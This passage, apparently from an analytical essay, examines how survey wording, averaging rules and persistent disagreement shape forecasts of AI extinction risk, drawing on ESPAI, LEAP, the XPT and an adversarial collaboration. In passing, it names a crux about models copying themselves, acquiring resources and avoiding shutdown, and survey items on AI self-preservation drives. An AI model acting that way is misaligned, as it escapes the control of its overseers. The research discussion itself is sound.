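Comparisons between surveys are more reliable than any single date, as long as the wording stays the same. The task forecast moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, although both surveys used the same mixture of questions. Even the wording that produced the later date in 2023 gave 34 years, which was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37. Opinion therefore probably did change, even though we don't know which wording gives the better date.

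Estimates of danger depend on wording too. When the survey asked for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. When it asked about this happening because people couldn't control advanced AI, the median was 10% and the mean 19.4%. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause such an outcome, so the second probability should not be higher than the first. The gap between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

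Karger's team found a far larger effect when they asked college graduates about the probability of extinction from AI. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning. Grace and colleagues suspect that AI researchers would react less strongly, because they have more quantitative training and because those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers. That is plausible, but their survey didn't test it.

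Wording doesn't always matter this much. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when AI would be able to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. Some people were assigned to give years and others to give probabilities, and the median forecasts of the two groups didn't differ significantly (*p* = 0.88). But the researchers' answers about the end of the century differed. When asked for the year by which the chance would reach 90%, the median researcher said 2100. When asked for the probability by 2100, the median researcher said 70%. People giving years couldn't answer "never", which may have pushed their forecasts earlier. A survey that finds no framing effect in the middle of the forecasts can therefore still have one at the extremes.

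### Combining the answers

Combining thousands of answers into one headline forecast requires further choices. Each ESPAI respondent gave three points, such as a 10% chance within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's points, then took the mean probability for each year. Adamczewski reanalysed the data with curves that pass through all three points, and with the median instead of the mean.

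The choice of curve made little difference to the combined forecast because most people's curves fitted their answers well enough. Some individual fits were very poor, however. One respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%.

The averaging rule mattered more. Suppose five experts put the chance of full automation by 2040 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 40% and 90%. The mean is 28% and the median is 5%. For 2100, they say 10%, 60%, 95%, 99% and 100%, with a mean of 73% and a median of 95%. The median makes the group sound more confident that automation won't come by 2040 but will come by 2100, because it preserves less of the minority's doubts than the mean does. Adamczewski uses the median mostly for convenience and has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

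Adamczewski also pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, giving each equal weight:

| Questions | Averaging rule | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 2110 date for occupations comes from this reanalysis and differs slightly from the published 2116. The 50% date for the pooled questions is 26 years later than the familiar 2047. Most of that difference comes from pooling the questions, because the two averaging rules give similar 50% dates when the questions are kept separate. The choice of rule affects the 20% and 80% dates more.

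If the questions about particular jobs distorted the occupation forecasts, pooling puts half of that distortion into the headline forecast. But reporting the two dates separately lets readers pick one. Of the first 20 papers citing the survey that Adamczewski checked, seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six of these gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and one gave both. Seven papers is a very small sample, but a reader who knew the survey only from them would probably think that AI researchers expected full automation by the middle of the century.

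### A share of votes reported as a probability

Survey organisers can also misread their own question. In an early round of LEAP, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. They then estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

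titotal, following up another reader's objection, explained why the two numbers differ. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share of votes is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%. Working backwards, a panellist with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would be giving rapid progress only about a 4% chance.

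The institute corrected the text, which now describes the 23% as the predicted share of panellists, but the correction doesn't show what people had in mind when they answered. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted giving a probability instead. Others probably did the same, since the scenarios took up several pages and the actual question was easy to forget. The average may well mix answers to two different questions.

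The institute had a good reason for the unusual wording, because people in 2030 may disagree about how fast progress has been, but anyone can count votes and score the forecasts. It also pointed out that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's main findings, and this question was only one of 18. titotal suggested asking panellists first for their own probability and then for a prediction about the panel.

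A critic separately objected that the same item's "slow" scenario was so ambitious that the label would make people expect too much. In that scenario, AI does about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an expert eight hours, and household robots load dishwashers. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" also covered slower progress, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

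### Testing the effect of an assumption or a wording

All these effects can be measured by changing one thing and seeing how far the forecast moves. For a survey, the organisers write two versions of a question and assign people to them at random. Each person sees only one version, because people who see both will try to be consistent. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in age, expertise and opinions, so a large difference in their answers probably comes from the wording.

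Suppose 400 people take part, with 200 answering each version of the question, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is 25 × √(2/200) = 2.5 points. If the average risk estimate is 20% for one version and 32% for the other, the wording has moved the average by 12 points, with a margin of error of about five. Surveying more people would narrow the margin but would not remove the 12-point effect, because the bias is systematic.

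Any two versions being compared should differ in only one respect. To find out why occupations seem so much harder to automate than tasks, ESPAI could use four versions, asking about either tasks or occupations, with or without the earlier questions about particular jobs. If the 69-year gap fell to 20 years without those earlier questions, they would account for most of the gap. LEAP could similarly ask half its panel for a probability of rapid progress and the other half for the share of votes. The institute says it already includes framing tests in the panel.

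The effect of reference classes on estimates can be tested this way too. Half the participants would read a comparison of AI with earlier technologies and half a comparison with a more intelligent species, before everyone estimated the risk. Testing a model requires no participants, because anyone with the code can change one input and run it again, as in the table of doubling times.

A large shift shows that the forecast depends heavily on what was changed, but it usually does not show which version is better. The two questions about extinction are an exception, because the narrower outcome cannot be more probable than the broader one. Forecasts that do not shift could still all be wrong, since people who have repeated the same number for years will probably give it however the question is worded.

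The test also covers only alternatives that somebody has thought of. If everyone designing a survey believes that existential risk will fall after this century, they are unlikely to write a version in which it doesn't, so it helps to have someone who disagrees write some of the questions.

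## What persistent disagreement reveals

Two groups of forecasters can study the same question, argue about it for months and still give probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred. Perfectly rational people could not do this under certain conditions, so a disagreement that persists after long discussion means at least one of those conditions does not hold. Working out which one helps show where a bias might be.

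### Aumann's agreement theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people cannot knowingly agree to disagree. As Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg explain in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), two people must give an event the same probability if they meet these conditions:

- They have the same prior, meaning that they would give the same probabilities if neither had seen any evidence.
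- They revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for taking account of new evidence.
- Their current probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge, so each person knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

Two forecasters can reach agreement without showing each other their evidence. Suppose a safety researcher and a superforecaster both start by giving some catastrophe a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. The researcher sees evidence that triples the odds, and says 25%. The superforecaster sees separate evidence that divides the odds by ten, and says 1.1%. Each can work out the strength of the other's evidence from the other's forecast. They can then combine the two pieces of evidence and both arrive at odds of 1 to 30, or 3.2%.

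This fails if they start from different reference classes. In the earlier toy calculation, a comparison with other human species gave a risk of 83% and a comparison with past technologies gave 4.5%. Suppose the researcher starts from the species comparison and the superforecaster from the technology comparison, and they agree that all their evidence together multiplies the odds by 0.3. The researcher ends at 60% and the superforecaster at 1.4%. The researcher's odds are still 105 times the superforecaster's, as they were at the start.

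Bostrom and colleagues call the assumption of identical priors problematic, and add that people may find it hard to make their honest probabilities common knowledge. A lasting disagreement can therefore have innocent causes, such as different starting assumptions or a failure to understand some of the evidence. People may also distrust each other, sometimes with good reason. If a superforecaster suspects that loyalty or funding partly explains a researcher's 25% forecast, that forecast is weaker evidence of danger, and the superforecaster is right to update less on it. The researcher may have similar doubts about the superforecaster's motives.

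### Four months without persuasion

The XPT gave experts and superforecasters plenty of time to converge. From June to October 2022, 169 people, about half from each group, went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but another post from the institute reverses the numbers.) The organisers offered money for accurate forecasts, explanations that persuaded other people, and correct predictions of other participants' answers.

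The table gives median probabilities for events before 2100. The figures for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and those for AI come from Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). In the AI rows, the experts are AI specialists.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
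| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. The AI experts' median for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'.

The two groups disagreed most about AI in percentage points, but in relative terms they disagreed almost as much about nuclear war. In the full results, the experts gave extinction from nuclear war a 0.55% chance and the superforecasters 0.074%, a ratio of about seven. People who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Part of the disagreement about AI may therefore be a broader disagreement about how easily humanity could die out.

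The tournament's format may also have prevented agreement. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely met the arguments about AI before, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions. One participant complained of waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the details had faded, and of being in a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that comment threads could change anyone's mind on such complex subjects. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

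The experts also had closer ties to a community that was already concerned about these risks. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This difference partly explains the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation, that people may look for confirmation once they are unlikely to be proven wrong. They argue that the lack of convergence would be more puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

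The pattern of extreme long-range forecasts fits this explanation, but it would also fit a sincere belief that AI becomes dangerous only once it is far more capable. Short-range results don't help much in choosing between the groups either. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the groups performed about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

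### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together, usually with a neutral moderator, to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

The institute recruited 11 sceptics from the XPT, nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and given good reasons. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended the first candidates, and the institute then searched more widely among safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

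The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the two medians don't describe experts and superforecasters in general. This selection explains why the groups began far apart but not why they stayed apart, although the sceptics had already spent four months in the XPT without being persuaded. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, recommended reading for the sceptics. If the funder's involvement made a difference, it probably strengthened the case for concern that the sceptics heard.

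Over the eight-week project, the median sceptic spent 80 hours taking part and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The concerned group had no equivalent programme of sceptical reading and speakers, so the study tested more thoroughly whether sceptics would change their minds than whether concerned participants would.

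Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. In this study, that meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
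| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. But three of those six said they did so because of the policy response to AI, as governments and the public were starting to pay attention after the release of GPT-4. Excluding one who corrected a typing error, five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so the group did not clearly move in either direction.

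A strict definition of catastrophe doesn't explain the gap. When the institute asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median forecast was 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible explanations for the disagreement:

1. The groups had not engaged with each other enough or did not understand each other's arguments.
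2. They expected different things to happen by 2030.
3. They expected different things to happen later.
4. They disagreed about matters much broader than AI.

The study provides moderate evidence against the first explanation. At the end, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and the two camps' lists largely matched. For example, both camps knew that sceptics think extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. Most participants were satisfied with the other group, though some still complained of misunderstandings. The survey also couldn't detect whether people who summarised an argument accurately had seriously considered that it might be right.

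### How much a crux is worth

To test the second explanation, participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned 33 of them into forecasting questions, most of which resolve by 2030. A good crux could change someone's estimate by a lot and has a reasonable chance of doing so. An event that would raise a forecaster's estimate of the risk tenfold is a poor crux if they are almost certain it won't happen.

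Rosenberg and colleagues combine these requirements in a measure called the value of information. It is the amount of uncertainty that a forecaster expects to lose by learning the answer. For a probability *p*, uncertainty can be measured as

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 1 when *p* is 50% and 0 when *p* is 0% or 100%. One of their examples is a concerned participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%. The calculation has four steps:

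1. The participant gives some event a 20% chance, and would lower the risk estimate to 6.2% if it happened.
2. The two possible future estimates must average out to the present one, weighted by their chances. The estimate if the event doesn't happen is therefore (25% − 0.2 × 6.2%) / 0.8 = 29.7%.
3. The participant's uncertainty is 0.81 now. It would be 0.34 if the event happened and 0.88 if it didn't, so the expected uncertainty after learning the answer is 0.2 × 0.34 + 0.8 × 0.88 = 0.77.
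4. Learning the answer removes about 0.04 of the original 0.81, or roughly 5%.

Learning whether the event in the example happens is worth about a twentieth as much as learning whether AI will cause a catastrophe, which would remove all of the uncertainty. By the same measure, the best of the study's questions was worth 5.3% for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median sceptic.

The sceptics couldn't expect their estimates to change much, whatever the question. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1% or more, because otherwise the average of their possible future estimates would be above 0.1%.

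Several popular topics turned out not to be cruxes. The median person in each camp would not change their forecast on learning whether the US economy had grown by 4% a year, whether the government had required testing of AI systems, or whether AI had become a partisan issue. These were ten-minute forecasts, and some of the questions may have been badly worded. Even so, differing views about economic growth are probably not the reason people disagree about extinction.

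### How much of the gap a crux can close

A question can matter to two people without its answer bringing their views closer together, so Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much each crux should narrow the gap between every sceptic and every concerned participant. The best question by this measure was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory.

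The report illustrates this with a sceptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael, both pseudonyms:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if testers find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake and Yael would disagree less if testers didn't find the abilities and more if they did, because Yael would then become much more worried and Blake hardly would. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two forecasters' odds of testers finding them into a 22% chance. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points, about one point smaller than now. The published figure is slightly different, a reduction of 1.2 points, or 5.35%.

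The gap should narrow only because Blake and Yael disagree about how likely the abilities are. If they both gave the abilities the same probability, the expected gap would be the same as today's, since each person's possible future estimates average out to their present one. The reduction of about 5% therefore measures how much of the dispute comes from their different expectations about this question.

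Suppose one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused an economic explosion by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. Whether that explosion happens would be an ideal crux, because their disagreement is about the economy and by 2030 they would almost agree about the risk. Nobody in the study found a question like this for the two camps.

The second explanation therefore accounts for little of the gap, at least when questions are taken one at a time. Several surprising events together might change people's minds much more, but the participants didn't give forecasts for combinations. The gap could also close faster if the best question is one nobody thought of.

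### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The institute asked them how likely AI was, within a thousand years, to cause extinction, halve the human population or reduce average well-being below 4 out of 10. The median estimate was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The concerned group put most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over the period.

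This question covers a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes, so either change could explain the agreement. The longer period probably matters more, because the groups were still far apart on mass death before 2100. The abstract of a 2025 journal article by many of the same researchers, posted on Philip Tetlock's Wharton School page, also reports that the differences shrank as the questions moved from 2100 to 2500 and beyond.

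The sceptics must expect the danger to grow later, or have been thinking mainly of outcomes that are terrible but not existential. If they had spread the same kind of risk evenly over the thousand years, their probability for the period before 2100 would be between 2% and 3%, roughly twenty times the 0.12% they gave for existential catastrophe.

Other answers suggest that much of the dispute is about speed. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

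Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. These reasons only partly explain the forecast that an AI better than people at almost all mental work would take another three and a half centuries to become dominant. The Forecasting Research Institute lists this long delay among its open questions. Participants may also have interpreted the question's wording differently. A commenter asked whether "displaced" would cover people who choose to follow AI advisers that faithfully represent their interests, and some participants may have counted that while others did not.

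Rosenberg and colleagues also found disagreement about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for such systems, and how well society would respond. The third explanation therefore has more support than the second, though most of these differences concern things nobody can check for decades.

### Long arguments and slow change

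The two camps also used different reference classes. Many sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes extinction within a few decades unlikely. The concerned group pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

The two camps also differed in how much they trusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps to happen in turn. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, puts the risk at 0.8⁵ = 33%. Someone who gives each step 25% puts it at 0.1%. Neither 80% nor 25% sounds extreme for a single step, but the resulting risk estimates are about as far apart as the camps' medians.

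Sceptics often argued that extinction would require too many steps. One concerned participant replied that survival requires many steps too. If five safeguards must all hold, and each has a 90% chance of doing so, the risk of failure is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%. The arithmetic is valid for both arguments, so a forecaster can't choose between them by counting steps alone, and has to judge whether extinction is the outcome that needs many things to happen or survival is.

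Sceptics said they would take real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour more seriously than theory. That protects them from clever but false arguments, but it would also make them slow to recognise a danger that gives little warning. The institute proposes testing whether people who trust theoretical arguments make better or worse forecasts in general. Until somebody does that, this difference explains why the groups disagree, but we don't know which habit is biased.

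Disagreement also persists in fields other than AI. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Calvin Isch, Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Asked whether the project had changed anyone's beliefs, about 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could run experiments to test their disagreements. The participants in the AI study had no experimental results to draw on, so it is not surprising that their views changed even less.

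### Waiting for one's peers

For each camp, the most valuable question that would resolve by 2030 was about the future opinions of people like its own members. The sceptics' question was whether the median XPT superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. If so, the median sceptic would raise their own risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano, would say they had halved their risk estimates. The median concerned participant gave this a 20% chance and would lower their own estimate from 25% to 6% if it happened.

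Rosenberg and colleagues offer two interpretations. People may simply defer to their social or intellectual peers, or they may reason that peers whose judgement they trust wouldn't change their minds without important new evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues consider the second more likely, and it is a rational reason to update. But if everyone in a camp waits for the others to update first, the camp could keep a mistaken forecast for a long time, as in an information cascade.

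We can't tell from the answers which interpretation is right, because both predict that people will follow their peers. To distinguish between the interpretations, the institute could tell forecasters why their peers had changed their minds. Forecasters who had treated the change only as a sign of new evidence would respond to the evidence, and their peers' numbers would add little, while those who defer would still want to match the numbers.

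Each camp also seemed to care more about its own authorities than about the other side's. For example, the median sceptic would not change their estimate at all if the alignment researchers halved theirs. This may not reflect distrust, because the questions about the two sides' authorities concerned changes in opposite directions. A sceptic at 0.1% has little reason to react when somebody who was very worried becomes less so. It would have been more revealing to ask what sceptics would do if the alignment researchers doubled their estimates.

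Learning the answer to the question about alignment researchers would probably widen the gap between the camps. Riley (a pseudonym), a concerned participant, put the risk at 30%, and would lower it to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and raise it to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, put the risk at one in a billion and wouldn't change it in either case. Riley gave the researchers a 20% chance of halving their estimates, and Claire gave them 1%. Combining their odds in the same way as before gives a chance of about 5%, so Riley will most likely end up more worried, and the expected gap grows from 30 percentage points to about 33.

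### Convergence without debate

People in the two studies changed their views little after hearing each other's arguments. LEAP shows how much views change over time. In summer 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. Panellists gave probabilities for levels on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

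| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, and the gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17. The level that the largest share of superforecasters considered most likely rose from 7 to 8. Both groups' averages are drawn from the 264 participants who answered both times, so new participants didn't cause the changes in them. However, about 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised theirs by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

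Nine months of news about AI therefore seem to have brought the groups closer together on this question than months of debate did on extinction. This may be because everyone could see AI's new capabilities, whereas no comparable evidence exists about whether it will wipe out humanity. The comparison is loose because the questions are so different. A very large impact can be good, so someone who moves AI from level 7 to level 8 hasn't necessarily become more worried.

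It is also too early to conclude that the experts had been right and the superforecasters were catching up, because nobody will know the answer to the question until 2040. Both groups raised their forecasts, which we would expect if both had underestimated AI in 2025, but also if both got carried away by the same impressive announcements.

### Why someone must be wrong

Two forecasters who know different things can disagree and both be well calibrated, but not if they still disagree after learning each other's forecasts. Suppose that on a thousand questions the concerned group says 20% and the sceptics, having heard this, still say 0.12%. The concerned group is well calibrated on these questions only if about 200 of the events happen, and the sceptics only if about one does, so at least one group must be miscalibrated.

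Both forecasts could easily be wrong, as Ezra Karger said of experts and forecasters in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The true figure could be 3%, or 60%. Averaging the two forecasts doesn't avoid the problem, because the result depends heavily on the method. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric average of the odds gives 1.7%. Choosing a method still means taking a side on how much the difference between a very small probability and a tiny one matters.

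The study narrows down where the error is likely to be. The camps disagree mainly about what will happen between 2030 and 2100, how quickly AI that surpasses people at mental work would gain control, and how far to trust theory when nothing similar has ever happened. But the study can't show which camp is biased. Either side's position could come from good judgement or from the hopes, loyalties and assumptions its members share.

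Disagreement also does not reveal errors that both sides make. The camps gave nearly identical chances, 90% and 88%, that AI would surpass people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Both numbers could be much too high, and eight more weeks of discussion between the same 22 people would probably not expose the error. To test that forecast, the organisers would have to recruit people who expect no such AI this century.

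## Clusters of opinion

Someone who thinks people could always switch off a misbehaving AI system often also thinks that the danger is exaggerated and that companies should build AGI soon. Many opinions about AI cluster like this, which is unsurprising when the opinions follow from one another. When they don't, people may have adopted them together without weighing the evidence for each, for example out of loyalty to a group or trust in the same few people.

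*Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) begins with a political example. Americans who reject climate science also tend to believe that widespread gun ownership carries little risk and that legalising marijuana would be too dangerous. A libertarian outlook could explain the first two beliefs but not the third.

Researchers mainly use correlation networks to see which opinions go together, and latent class analysis to sort people into groups with similar answers.

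### Correlation networks

A correlation measures how closely two sets of answers rise and fall together, from −1 (always in opposite directions) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (always together). Building a network takes four steps:

1. Ask many people how far they agree with each statement on a list.
2. Calculate the correlation for every pair of statements. Nine statements make 36 pairs.
3. Draw a point for each statement, and join two points if their correlation passes a threshold.
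4. Look for groups of points with many lines between them.

Two statements may have a line between them only because both are related to a third. *SimPol* (2026), which builds networks of political beliefs from a European survey, also uses a stricter version that keeps a line only if two beliefs still go together after controlling for all the others. This is a partial correlation. For statements A and B and a single third statement C, it is

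(*r*_AB − *r*_AC × *r*_BC) / √((1 − *r*_AC²)(1 − *r*_BC²)).

If A and B each correlate at 0.6 with C and at 0.36 with each other, their partial correlation controlling for C is zero, because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

### Field's two clusters

Field built a plain correlation network from the 2025 survey of 111 AI experts. Field used the language model Claude to extract objections from 42 interviews with AI experts about existential risk, then turned the nine main ones into survey statements. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

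| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | Not shown |
| Some AIs may deserve moral concern | 57% | Not shown |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | Not shown |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | Tool |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | Tool |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | Tool |
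| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | Agent |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | Not shown |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | Agent |

Field joined two points if their correlation was at least 0.25 and would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. This produced two clusters, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People who held the tool beliefs tended to want AGI sooner and to know less about AI safety research. Field concludes that experts hold two distinct world views.

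The correlations are probably real. If the nine statements were unrelated, we would expect fewer than one of the 36 pairs to reach 0.25 in a sample of this size. But a correlation of 0.25 is weak. If half of all people agree with each of two statements, it means 62.5% of those who agree with one also agree with the other, compared with 37.5% of those who don't.

The network also groups statements, not people. The share of respondents who agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated (a tool belief) and the share who agreed that researchers should be concerned about them (an agent belief) add up to 120%, so at least 20% agreed with both.

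Field chose the five statements in the network because they had the strongest correlations, which makes opinions look more closely linked than they were. The omitted statement about moral concern for AIs had little correlation with the rest. The five included statements nearly imply or contradict one another. For instance, an AI with no goals of its own would have no drive to preserve itself, so a consistent person who agrees that AI lacks its own goals should reject the statement that it has such a drive.

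Opinions cluster much less tightly when a survey asks a longer and more varied list of questions. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports the opinions of 480 researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots. Those who thought language models could understand language were more likely to think that recent progress was leading toward AGI, with a correlation of 0.42. But the combination of answers that best separated the researchers accounted for only 11.7% of the variation between them. It was mostly about the value of building ever larger models. Almost a quarter agreed both that their field would be good for the world and that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century. In the paper's words, people "cannot be cleanly split into these camps". The survey predates ChatGPT, and opinions may have hardened since.

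### Familiarity with AI safety

Field also asked how well people knew four AI safety concepts. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same things, such as self-preservation. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. People who knew the concept better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Among those familiar with scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

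Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But concern could come first, since someone who finds the danger silly has little reason to learn the vocabulary. Joining the safety community could also give people both the vocabulary and the concern.

The survey's roughly ten safety researchers (9% of respondents), most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study, could account for most of the correlation. (Field's averages for them are all multiples of one-seventh, so they may describe only seven people.) On a five-point scale, they rated the statement that risks are overstated at 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. Suppose they were also two points more familiar with instrumental convergence than everyone else, and that familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.3. With the published standard deviation of 1.19 for the statement, this group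 alone would produce a correlation of

0.09 × 0.91 × 2 × (−1.7) / (1.3 × 1.19) = −0.18,

even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among the other 91%. Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would show how much of it remains.

The survey included an experiment too. Each person read one of four short texts, assigned at random:

- the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of fears about alignment
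- an essay by the technologist Bill Joy on the dangers of several technologies
- part of a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk

Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned, but the changes were too small to rule out chance, and the four texts had similar effects. Field thinks this supports the idea that people have robust world views.

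The experiment was too small to support that. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, or about 22 per text. With groups that small, a difference between two final averages would have to be about 0.7 points on the five-point scale to be statistically significant. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading would detect smaller shifts. But five minutes of reading shouldn't change an expert's mind much, whether their views come from loyalty or from years of studying the evidence.

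### Latent class analysis

Latent class analysis sorts people instead of statements. It assumes the population consists of a few hidden groups, or classes, and that within a class, a person's answer to one question doesn't help predict their answer to another. All the correlation between answers then comes from differences between the classes.

Suppose 60% of people belong to a worried class, whose members each have an 80% chance of agreeing with each of three warnings about AI. Members of the other 40% each have a 20% chance. Worried people who agree with the first two warnings but not the third make up 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 7.7% of everyone, and unworried people who give the same answers make up 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.3%. Someone who gives these answers is therefore 86% likely to belong to the worried class. In a real study, nobody knows the percentages in advance, so a computer searches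 for the ones that make the whole set of answers most likely.

Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, applied the method to 5,255 American adults whom the Pew Research Center surveyed in August 2024. Six of their nine questions asked how concerned people were about biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, weaker human connection and job losses. The other three asked whether people were more excited or more concerned about AI, whether they trusted it with important decisions, and whether regulation had gone far enough.

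Researchers have to choose the number of classes themselves. An extra class makes it easier to fit the data, so they usually compare models by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for complexity:

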